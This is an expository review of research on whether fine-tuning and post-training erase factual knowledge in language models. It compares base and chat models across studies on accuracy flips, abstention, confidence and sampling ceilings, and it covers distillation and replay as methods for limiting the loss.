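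The study's best evidence doesn't depend on the labels. When the researchers asked the lost questions again with four solved examples in the prompt, the model answered 90.0% of them correctly. Neither the examples nor the medical training had supplied the missing facts, so apart from a few lucky guesses, the knowledge behind these answers had not been erased.

The format failures alone also can't account for the 90% recovery rate. Even if all 232 were recovered, 38 of the 270 recoveries must have come from the other 68 questions. Some of these were presumably scoring artefacts and refusals, but the prompt may well have corrected some wrong names too. If so, those wrong names resulted from a prompt that suited the model badly, a possibility that the coding of Llama-2's errors couldn't exclude.

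The tuned model still failed on the remaining questions, about 30 in all. These are the best candidates for erased knowledge, but the evidence is weak. Some of the original model's right answers will have been lucky guesses, so even a model with no medical fine-tuning would probably miss a few of the 300 questions under a new prompt.

### Holding the tuned model close to the original

The same researchers proposed a way to prevent the damage, which they call recall-anchored distillation. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another model's output probabilities. Here the model to be imitated is the original Llama, before any medical training. While the tuned version learns from the medical questions, it also reads passages of general text, and the training penalizes it whenever its probabilities for the next token drift away from the original's. In simplified form, the quantity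 to be minimized is

L = L_medical + α · D(p_original, p_tuned)

where L_medical is the ordinary loss on the medical questions, D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are on the general text, and α sets how much the drift counts. The researchers used α = 1.5. Since they had trained with LoRA, they didn't need a second copy of the model to compare against. They could get the original's probabilities by switching the added parameters off.

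The method recovered part of the loss. Llama scored 51.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 44.0% after plain fine-tuning, which is a little over a third of the way back to 65.0%. On PopQA it scored 15.2% instead of 11.6%. It learned to answer the medical questions just as well, scoring 60.1% against 59.4% for plain fine-tuning. Different ways of measuring the drift gave similar results, with TriviaQA scores between 51.4% and 52.9%.

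The penalty applies throughout training, so it prevents answers from being lost rather than recovering them afterwards. If a model trained with the penalty still answers "Peter Blake", that shows that medical training need not remove this answer, but not that the model tuned without the penalty still has the fact. Exact match also doesn't measure how much of the 7.7-point gain comes from better recall and how much from shorter answers. The researchers print an example of each.

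Mixing the same general text into the training as ordinary data, a method known as replay, made the results worse. The TriviaQA score fell to 32.9%, eleven points below plain medical fine-tuning, and the PopQA score fell to 3.4%. So the benefit can't come from repeated exposure to general text.

Replay and the distillation penalty use a passage differently. Suppose the text reads "The gallery reopened in" and the next word is "March". Replay teaches the model the passage itself, making "March" more probable and other words less probable. The distillation penalty preserves the original model's predictions. If that model gave "March" 8%, "May" 7% and "2004" 5%, the penalty trains the tuned model to keep those proportions, regardless of which word came next.

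Mathematically, the two coincide if the original model wrote the text itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, set this out using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned) = E[log p_original(x) − log p_tuned(x)]

The average E is over texts x that the original model generates. The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model, so training can reduce only the second, and reducing it is the same as ordinary next-token training on those texts. This equivalence doesn't hold for text from another source, where ordinary training pulls the model towards that source.

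Marek and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Meta hasn't published the model's pretraining data, so they used another model's data instead. Ordinary replay of this text increased forgetting, while a KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated it. They also pretrained a small model themselves, which let them replay its real pretraining data. In that model, ordinary replay did nearly as well as the penalty.

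Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replaying generic pretraining data can even help with the new task, making their small models up to 1.87 times as data-efficient on it. The poor result in the medical experiment probably has more to do with the replayed text than with replay itself. That text could at best approximate what Llama had seen in pretraining.

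Such a penalty may protect some real knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on short factual questions, half about facts it already knew and half about facts it didn't. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell by about 15 points. When they trained it only on facts it already knew, its accuracy on those other facts didn't fall in this way. Both versions practised the same question format, so format can't explain the difference. A penalty much like the one in the medical experiment reduced the drop to about 2 points.

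Medical exams contain many facts that an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know, so the medical training probably did some damage of this kind alongside the format failures. Some of the wrong entities among the 68 may come from that damage.

### Why the two sets of labels differ

The medical researchers used exact match to decide what counted as a lost answer, so their sample of failures included correct names followed by an explanation, which they labelled "format or verbosity". Thakur and colleagues applied their error codes only after human markers had checked the answers and accepted ones like these.

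We can estimate how Llama-2's errors would have looked if they had been selected by exact match. Llama-2 70B base got 335 questions right by human marking, but the chat model matched a reference answer exactly on only 145 of all 400. At least 190 of the 335 would therefore have counted as lost. Only 56 of those are real losses, so at least 134, or 71%, would have been correct answers in the wrong form. That is close to the 77.3% in the medical experiment, though partly by luck, since the medical researchers also used exact match to decide which questions the original model got right. Still, selecting errors this way should produce a large majority of format failures in a wordy model, whatever happened to its knowledge.

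The prompts also filtered out some errors. Llama-2's chat model had five solved examples in its prompt when it answered "Caulfield", and in the medical experiment four examples brought back 90% of the lost answers. The errors that Thakur and colleagues coded had therefore remained after both human marking and a prompt with examples. Their nearest counterpart in the medical experiment is the some 30 questions that the model still got wrong with examples. Nobody has published a breakdown of those 30. If most of the wrong answers were plausible names, the two studies would agree quite well.

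As a rough check, suppose that the 22.7% share of losses without a format label applies to the whole 21-point drop on TriviaQA. Wrong entities, scoring artefacts and refusals would then together account for about five points of the drop. That is roughly similar to the human-marked gap of 6.25 points for Llama-2 7B, the pair closest in size, though the five-point estimate depends on a program's labels.

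I doubt that selection explains everything, because the training was so different.

The medical model was trained on only one kind of task, which didn't reward short answers to trivia questions. A habit learned from such narrow material may be shallow, which would explain why four examples undid most of it. Llama-2's chat models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of requests and then RLHF, which changed the models' own parameters instead of adding a small, removable set. This training could more easily have altered how the models recall facts, and perhaps damaged the facts themselves, so the 90% recovery rate may not hold for Llama-2.

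### Error types without a base model

Several other studies have classified the factual errors of chat models, but they didn't test base models, so they can't show which errors post-training caused.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, had people label the errors in 600 longer responses from ChatGPT and two Llama-2 chat models. The most common type was naming the wrong entity, which made up 48.3% of the errors. Chat training may cause these errors, but the result would fit equally well if the base models made them just as often.

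Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023), in *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, tried to separate facts the model lacked from facts it failed to recall. GPT-3.5 got 70 of 200 questions wrong, and they classed 46 of these errors as factual. For each of the 46, they asked for the underlying fact directly, then repeated the original question in the same conversation. The model answered correctly in 6 cases, so they attributed those errors to recall and the other 40 to memory. Forty is an upper limit on the missing facts, because other prompts might have recovered some of them. Without results from the base model, we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 lost any of the 40 in post-training or never had them.

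Even a category called "knowledge gap" has this problem. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) has useful separate codes for gaps in specialist knowledge and failures of format, but when an answer shows both, a fixed order of priority puts it under knowledge. A program that checks for verbosity first would put the same answer under format, so two studies could report opposite results from identical answers.

### What a fair comparison would need

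A fair comparison would train two copies of the same base model, one on medical questions and the other on general chat. People would mark all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Labellers would then record errors of form and content separately, so that a long answer with the wrong name counts as both long and wrong. Otherwise the result would depend on which fault the labeller looks for first.

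At least two people should label each error, because error types are harder to agree on than correctness. Annotators in the study by Mishra and colleagues agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on its exact type. The base model's errors also need labels, as do the questions that only the tuned model gets right. Without these labels, chance differences on borderline questions look like damage from fine-tuning.

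Each model should also answer in both a shared format and the format that suits it best. In an experiment with other models, *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) found that fine-tuning caused a loss of 3.1 points when every model used the same plain-text format and 1.6 points when each used its best one, so the choice of format accounted for about half of the apparent loss.

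Finally, someone would have to ask the lost questions again, with new prompts and several samples for each, and ask the base model the same questions to see how many it still answers correctly. None of this would take much time or computing. Thakur and colleagues estimate that their whole error analysis took five hours of human work and an hour and a half on a graphics processor.

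## Question-by-question comparisons across many model pairs

On a large set of multiple-choice tests, Llama-3.1-8B scores about the same before and after Meta's post-training, but the base and chat models get different questions right. After adjusting for lucky guesses, the chat model lost 10.8 points on questions the base model had answered correctly and gained 11.4 points on questions the base model had missed. The average score shows only the net gain of 0.6 points.

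Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, which compares nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They argue that facts are not interchangeable, so an average score suits them poorly. A model that learns one American president and forgets another keeps the same score, but it now gets questions about the second president wrong. Similarly, a chat model's progress in algebra doesn't show whether it still knows about Peter Blake.

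### Counting flips and allowing for guesses

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting, F, as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that changes from incorrect to correct. The change in accuracy is BT − F, so a fall of ten points could mean ten points lost and none gained, or 25 lost and 15 gained. "Forgetting" in this sense does not indicate why the answers changed.

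Some flips are only luck. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. Every lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so at accuracy a, the share of questions that the model gets right by luck is

x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

With four options and 80% accuracy, 6.7% of the answers are lucky and the model really knows 73.3%. A lucky answer before training adds to forgetting if the model gets the question wrong afterwards. Harmon and colleagues treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities:

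F_chance = (1 − a_pre) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

They subtract this from F and set any negative result to zero. The correction for backward transfer works out to the same number.

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is (0.20 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.02, or two points, so raw forgetting of ten points becomes eight. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but arrive at about six, which implies a correction of four points. They may have subtracted both the correction for forgetting and the one for backward transfer. The example is only an illustration, so the mistake doesn't necessarily affect their results.

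The independence assumption matters more. A model could score 80% both times with no change in its knowledge, but guess afresh whenever it doesn't know the answer. Three-quarters of its correct guesses would turn wrong the second time, producing five points of apparent forgetting. The formula would remove only 1.3 of those points, because it assumes that a question the model guessed correctly is no more likely than the average question to be answered wrong the second time. That would leave 3.7 points of apparent forgetting and as much apparent "backward transfer".

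Real models don't guess purely at random, and one that always favours the same option will flip less often than random guessing would. On the other hand, Harmon and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6, which adds random flips. Their results for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, give a rough idea of the noise, because they suspect its last round of training hardly changed it. It shows 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer overall, and 2.5 and 3.4 on the questions they class as knowledge. Smaller models guess more often, so their noise is probably greater, but losses well above ten points are still too large to dismiss as noise.

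### Where instruction tuning costs answers

Each cell in the table gives the points lost, then the points gained, when the developers turned base models into instruct models. Both figures are corrected for guessing.

| Category | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 10.8 / 11.4 |
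| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |

Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting as low to moderate overall, with much more forgetting in culture and knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. This seems to support the unlearning account, since the models appear to have lost knowledge while improving at reasoning.

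The names of the categories are misleading, though. "Culture" consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems: judging whether a statement about sport is plausible and recommending a film. "Knowledge" combines a task about counting objects, a reading test on short stories, and two parts of MMLU called "miscellaneous" and "global facts". Only the MMLU parts mainly test stored facts. Most of the history, geography and politics is under "liberal arts", where the Qwen models lost 5.3 to 8.7 points and gained nearly as many. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests because they showed similar patterns of loss and gain, which makes some categories more likely to stand out.

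They conclude that larger models forget less. The totals for Qwen2.5 fit this, falling from 8.5 points at 3 billion parameters to 6.7 at 32 billion. In the knowledge category, however, the loss rises from 6.8 points at 3B to 15.0 at 7B and 23.4 at 14B, then falls to 15.3 at 32B. This is only partly because larger models have more knowledge to lose, since the loss as a share of what each base model knew by this measure also rises, from 14% at 3B to 26% at 7B and 30% at 14B, then falls to 22% at 32B.

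After correction for guessing, the four base models scored between 47.3% and 76.9% on the knowledge questions, with the 14B model highest. The four instruct models all scored between 52.5% and 61.3%. If post-training had erased facts, it would have had to erase the most from the 14B model and yet raise the smallest model's score. It seems more likely that something common to the instruct models held their scores down, such as one task that they all handle badly in the required format. The tables report scores only for the category as a whole, so they can't show whether this happened.

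### Lost facts or a different test

Harmon and colleagues prompted the base and instruct models differently. They asked the instruct models to think step by step and finish with a line such as "Answer: B", without showing them any examples. They gave the base models solved examples to teach them the format. These examples included the reasoning on most tests but not on MMLU, so the base models answered MMLU questions directly while the instruct models could reason first. Some of the gains in mathematics must come from the difference in prompting. It could also have changed some answers to factual questions from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

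Any model that ignores the required last line also loses points. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that this explained several of the worst results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 21.4 points overall, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained on code wrote a number where the prompt asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen's coding models seemed to have forgotten a lot when the researchers used the instruct-style prompt, but much less when they added solved examples. Adding four examples also made the model trained on medical questions seem to have forgotten much less.

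Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that is still in the model. They add that the gains often come from better elicitation of knowledge the base model already had. *CapTrack* (2026) likewise reports that the damage from legal and medical post-training went well beyond stored knowledge and was worst in robustness and default behaviour.

Flips can be common even after very light training. The 7-billion-parameter model s1.1 started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained for a few passes on a small set of worked solutions. It lost 7.7 points and gained 9.1, close to the 8.2 and 11.0 from full instruction tuning at the same size. So little training is unlikely to have erased that much of what these benchmarks test, so most of the flips probably reflect noise and a new way of approaching the questions. But light training didn't reproduce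 the spike in losses on the knowledge category, where s1.1 lost only 5.7 points, compared with 15.0 for instruction tuning.

These results are hard to apply to wrong names mainly because the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Like the model trained on medical questions, a chat model may still choose the right option after it stops producing the answer itself, and the measure would count that fact as retained. A model could therefore show low forgetting on these benchmarks and still have heavy losses on open questions, like those of Llama-2 70B chat. A wrong choice also reveals little about the kind of error, because the model had to choose one of the listed names and could not decline.

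### Wrong more often, or silent more often

Open-ended questions let a model decline to answer. In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) gave 26 models 3,000 factual questions drawn equally from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions (real search queries). They removed questions whose answers change over time. They gave base and tuned models the same instruction, to answer directly and say "unsure" if they didn't know. GPT-4o checked any answer that didn't match the reference exactly.

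Each answer counted as correct, wrong or uninformative. Uninformative answers include statements of uncertainty, but also empty answers and endless repetition. The table gives the percentages for prompts with four solved examples, listing the base model first.

| Pair | Correct | Wrong | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 42.0 → 27.9 | 54.6 → 26.9 | 3.3 → 45.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 59.8 → 34.1 | 38.2 → 14.6 | 2.0 → 51.3 |
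| Llama-3 8B | 48.2 → 39.3 | 49.3 → 54.0 | 2.5 → 6.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 63.6 → 58.1 | 33.7 → 38.4 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 → 28.6 | 50.1 → 39.5 | 2.8 → 31.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 40.5 → 14.2 | 56.5 → 16.2 | 3.0 → 69.6 |

All the tuned models gave fewer correct answers than their base models. The cause can't be the same in every pair, but an ordinary accuracy score would not show the difference. Llama-2 70B chat gave less than half as many wrong answers as its base model and left half the questions unanswered. When it answered, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 61% for the base model. The Llama-3 instruct models rarely declined to answer and made more errors than their base models.

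These totals don't show which questions flipped, but they do limit how much of each loss could come from wrong answers or from non-answers. Llama-2 70B chat lost at least 25.7 points of correct answers. Its wrong answers make up only 14.6% of all questions, so at least 11 points of the loss must be questions it left unanswered. For Llama-3 8B, correct answers fell by nine points, and uninformative answers can explain at most 6.7 of them. At least two points must therefore be new wrong answers, and the true figure could be much higher.

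Llama-2 70B chat behaved very differently for Thakur and colleagues, who asked only for short answers and found almost no refusals. The questions weren't the same, but much of the difference is probably because their prompt didn't invite the model to say "unsure". Some of its wrong names may be guesses it would have withheld if it had that option. If so, they are weaker evidence of a firm false belief, but that wouldn't explain why the right name was no longer the model's best guess.

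A change of policy can also make a base model give fewer correct answers, without any training. Zheng and colleagues replaced two of the four examples in the prompt with questions that nobody could answer, followed by "unsure". Correct answers fell from 48.2% to 36.3% for Llama-3 8B base and from 59.8% to 46.0% for Llama-2 70B base. The models' parameters did not change, so none of these losses can be due to erased facts. The 13.8-point drop in Llama-2 70B is larger than the 11.5-point gap that Thakur and colleagues found between its base and chat versions.

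The new examples hardly changed how Llama-3 8B Instruct answered. With them, it gave 38.7% correct and 54.6% wrong answers, so it was correct slightly more often than its base model and wrong far more often. Yet it can decline when a question has no known answer. On a second set of 3,000 questions, about invented people and future events, it gave an uninformative response to 69.4% with the ordinary four examples, compared with 6.5% for its base model. It seems to decline when a name is unfamiliar but still guess about people and things it has read about.

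Post-training can appear to increase or reduce wrong answers depending on whether the prompt includes examples. Without examples, Llama-2 7B chat gave twice as many wrong answers as its base model (47.4% against 23.7%) and slightly more correct ones. The base model gave no usable answer to nearly 45% of the questions, presumably because many of its responses were empty or repetitive. With four examples, the base model answered almost every question, and the chat model gave half as many wrong answers as it did.

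In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models with 15 natural wordings for each task, and sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The tuned models were correct more often, but they also avoided less and gave many more plausible wrong answers. This increase in wrong answers doesn't by itself show that the models lost knowledge, mainly because much of the avoidance in the untuned models was text that nobody could interpret as an answer. A model that goes from such text to a wrong answer hasn't lost a fact, since it gave no correct answer before. Most of the tasks, such as long additions, anagrams and reformatting text, also didn't involve recalling facts.

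### Newer models

More recent evidence suggests that the direction of the change still depends on the training. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions that they can't properly answer, and compared Llama 3.1 with versions from each stage of Tülu, an openly documented post-training recipe. Supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training brought most of the improvement, but the reinforcement learning that followed made the models worse at declining. The tuned models also declined too often on questions about out-of-date information. These results concern questions where declining is the right response, so they don't measure how many facts the models lost.

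In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how confident models are when they are wrong. They asked five pairs of base and instruct models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, while the instruct models each gave between 560 and 2,061. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and judged 493 to be real falsehoods, so scoring artefacts can't explain the difference.

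The total number of errors can't have risen nearly as much as the number of confident errors, which grew tenfold or more. If a model gives a wrong answer with 60% confidence before post-training and 96% afterward, that answer is added to the count even though the model has lost no knowledge. Confident correct answers also became between 1.7 and 3.6 times as common, so the instruct models were more confident in general. Huang and colleagues don't count declined questions separately, and their accuracy figures conflict. The instruct models are less accurate than their base models on these questions in one table and more accurate in another. The results are good evidence that post-training raises confidence in false answers, but they can't show how many correct answers it removed.

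*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a design better suited to separating what a model knows from how it answers. It tests a model on short factual questions twice, once allowing it to decline and once requiring an answer. The experiment took Qwen3, which was already post-trained, and trained it further with equal rewards for a correct answer and an admission of uncertainty. The resulting model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions when allowed to, but when required to answer it was as accurate as the original model. Running the same two tests on Llama-2 70B and its chat version would show how many of the chat model's missing answers return when it has to guess.

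## The same prompt for both versions, sampled many times

In most comparisons so far, the base and chat models received different prompts, so an unsuitable prompt could explain part of the gap between them. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, gave both versions of four models the same unfinished sentences to complete. The chat versions of Google's two Gemma 3 models still gave far fewer correct answers than the base versions, while an older Gemma model and a Mistral model lost much less. Khalil and Mourad call this loss the "instruction tax" and conclude that the larger Gemma 3 model "forgot facts it learned".

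The experiment is good evidence that post-training caused a loss in Gemma 3 that the prompt can't explain. It is much weaker evidence of forgetting, because sampling can also miss an answer that has only become rare.

### Unfinished sentences

Khalil and Mourad compared the two versions to choose a model for a competition. Entrants had to extract facts from a language model, such as the countries that border the Dominican Republic, the city where a person died or the area of a lake. The organizer, the AKBC (2026) workshop on automated knowledge base construction, banned search, outside data and further training, and limited each system to 32 billion parameters. The main choices left were which model to use and how to prompt it.

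Their completion prompts are unfinished text rather than questions. In the competition system, the prompt for an area gives a few complete sentences, for example that the total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres, and then breaks off partway through a sentence about another place, where a number would naturally come next. The prompts have no chat template or instructions, so the text can be identical for both versions of a model, unlike the prompts that Thakur and colleagues wrote for Llama-2.

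For a quick comparison of models, Khalil and Mourad asked for the areas of 100 places in several wordings, such as "The area of X is", and sampled 8 to 12 answers from each model. An answer within 5% of the reference counted as correct. The "voted" score is the share of places for which the model's most common answer was correct, using whichever wording worked best for that model. The "ceiling" is the share for which a correct answer appeared at least once, which is the highest score any method of choosing among the samples could reach.

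| Pair | Base model, completion (voted) | Chat model, chat prompt (voted) | Chat model, completion (voted) | Ceiling, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

Changing the prompt made little difference to the chat models' scores. The chat version of Gemma-3-27B scored 0.59 with its own prompt format and 0.58 with the base model's, while the base model scored 0.88. Comparing scores across prompts is a much better test of whether the prompt explains the gap than Thakur and colleagues' check of whether the wrong answers are coherent.

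Neither format let the chat model reason before answering, though, which can make a large difference. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, entered the same competition with an instruct model, Mistral-Small-24B. When they asked it for areas directly, it scored 0.55. When they had it first work out which place the question meant, then recall the area and convert the units, it scored 0.82 without any outside information. Similar prompting might recover some of Gemma 3's missing areas.

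The scores have other weaknesses. Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording on the same 100 places they scored it on, which inflates every model's score, especially when its results vary a lot between wordings. They acknowledge this and recommend using the scores only to rank models. With so few questions, the eight-point gaps for Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Nemo could be due to chance, but the gaps of about 30 points for the Gemma 3 models are too large for that. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the chat models' ceilings come from the chat prompt or the completion prompt. This probably matters little, since the voted scores are similar under both.

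An area is also a different kind of fact from a name. If a model rounds Lake Constance's 536 square kilometres to 500, it is off by 6.7% and gets no credit, even though it has kept most of the information. It also fails if it answers 207, the area in square miles. A chat model could therefore lose marks by becoming less precise or switching units, but neither change would make it answer Patrick Caulfield instead of Peter Blake. Khalil and Mourad also tested stadium capacities, and the base model did at least as well as the chat model in all four pairs, but capacities are also numbers.

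### How much of the gap is in the weights

The competition system samples 64 to 256 completions per question and keeps the answers that recur. When the answer is an area, it groups numbers within 5% of each other and returns the median of the largest group. With this system, the base version of Gemma-3-27B scored 0.684 on the official test set of 475 questions. The chat version scored 0.568 in a separate system that Khalil and Mourad built around its chat interface. To test the chat version fairly, they included six solved examples in each prompt, varied the hints about how to approach the question, and added a yes-or-no check of every candidate answer.

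The gap of 0.116 therefore combines changes in the weights (the model's parameters), the prompt, and how the system picks its answers. To separate them, Khalil and Mourad put the chat version into the completion system and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Changing the weights alone lowered the score by 0.085, nearly three-quarters of the gap. The other 0.031 comes from the changes in the prompt and in how answers are picked. The chat version scored about 0.60 in the completion system, slightly better than in the system designed for it.

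The same change of weights also cost Gemma-3-12B 0.085, but it cost Mistral-Nemo only 0.016 and Gemma-2-27B nothing.

These scores come from questions that weren't used to choose the prompts, so the choice of wording can't explain them. But the scores measure more than recall, because nearly a fifth of the questions have no correct answer, such as which city a living person died in. A system gets full marks on those questions for returning nothing. Some of the 0.085 could come from a chat model naming a city anyway, which would be a change in how it answers rather than a lost fact.

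Gemma-2-27B, which has the same developer as Gemma-3-27B and is about the same size, shows that post-training doesn't have to reduce recall by this measure. The base versions of Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-12B both scored 0.72 on the areas, but their chat versions scored 0.64 and 0.32 on the same kind of prompt, so higher base scores don't explain the larger losses in the Gemma 3 models. The likely cause is something in how Google trained Gemma 3. The two Gemma 3 models probably share much of their training recipe, so they are not fully independent cases. None of the four pairs is from the Llama-2 family.

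### What ten samples can miss

The case for forgetting rests on how often the correct area is missing from every sample. If chat training had only moved it from the most likely answer to the second most likely, it should still appear in some of the samples. For Gemma-3-27B, the number of places for which it never appeared rose from 5 in the base version to 31 in the chat version.

But ten samples can easily miss an answer that a model still gives occasionally. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n samples is

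1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to three sample sizes: roughly that of the quick comparison, the 64 that the competition system draws for an area, and 1,000.

| Probability of the correct answer | 10 samples | 64 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 63% |

Suppose post-training left all 95 of Gemma-3-27B's findable answers in the model but lowered the probability of 29 of them to 1%. Ten samples per question would include about three of those 29. If all of the other 66 appeared, the ceiling would fall from 0.95 to 0.69, as Khalil and Mourad observed, even though the model had lost no facts.

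The sampling settings can make rare answers rarer. A temperature below 1 sharpens a model's probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. The competition system samples at 0.7. If a model gives a wrong token a 90% probability and the right one 10%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the right one to about 4%, and its chance of appearing at least once in ten samples falls from 65% to 35%.

Drawing more samples helps, but even 1,000 can miss a fact that the model still encodes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" only 1.2%, so ten samples would include "Volvo" about 11% of the time. The full reference answer, "Volvo Buses", didn't appear once in 1,000 samples, but a classifier trained on the model's internal states ranked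 it first. Across three instruct models, about 9% of the questions had a reference answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples but that the classifier ranked above every wrong candidate. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test the base versions, so these misses may have nothing to do with post-training. Training can also make such answers common. In *Beyond Reasoning*, by Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), reinforcement learning on other questions moved 6–13% of the answers missing from 128 samples to first place.

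The ceiling can also overstate what a base model knows. A model might know a lake's area only to within a factor of two and spread its guesses evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. Each guess would have about a 14% chance of landing within 5% of the truth, so ten guesses would include a correct one 79% of the time. If post-training made the model repeat one of those guesses every time, its ceiling on such questions would drop from 79% to 14% with no change in what it knows. Lucky guesses can't explain most of Gemma-3-27B's results, because scattered guesses wouldn't win the vote on 88 places out of 100. They may explain some of the seven places where the base model produced the right area but that answer didn't win the vote.

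### Narrower answers after post-training

Do chat models really settle on fewer answers? Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. Their measure, the branching factor, is

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's output and N is its length in tokens. A model that always chooses evenly among 12 tokens has a branching factor of 12. A factor of 1.2 means about as much uncertainty as a choice between two tokens at 95% and 5%.

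In pairs of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, post-training cut the branching factor by two to five times overall. At the start of the output it could fall from 12 to 1.2, and a short reply to a factual question usually starts with the answer. Only the chat models had chat templates, though, and the tasks included news writing, stories and multiple choice, but not short factual questions. Yang and colleagues could also narrow a base model's output by starting it with a few words in a chat model's style. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that already existed in the base model.

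Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the diversity of a model's responses fell at each stage of training. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after every stage. They drew 16 responses per prompt from each version, with the same sampling settings, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. For the instruct model, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's diversity, preference training another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%, which left 34%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. In a separate line of Olmo models that reason before answering, switching off the reasoning didn't restore the diversity, so the loss was in the weights and not in the format of the response.

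Differences in confidence also seem to come from the weights rather than the chat template. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that instruct models estimate their own accuracy less reliably than base models do, with or without a chat template.

When post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives, whether the model can still solve as many problems over many tries depends on which answer it comes to favour. Every version of Olmo 3 solved 94–97% of school maths problems at least once in 16 tries. On a single try, the base model was right only 56% of the time, and the final reasoning model 93%. Here post-training mostly removed wrong answers without reducing the share of problems the model could solve in 16 tries.

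On harder questions the opposite can happen. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared 256 responses to each maths problem from two small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning. The answers became less varied at every level of difficulty. On the harder problems, the models often settled on a wrong answer, which made right answers even rarer. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised the share of maths problems a model solved on its first try but lowered the share it solved at least once in 32 tries.

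After post-training, Gemma 3's voted score on completion prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.58, so for at least 30 places a wrong area must have become more likely than the right one. Narrowing alone can't explain this, because sharpening the probabilities would have left the most likely answer, and therefore the voted score, unchanged.

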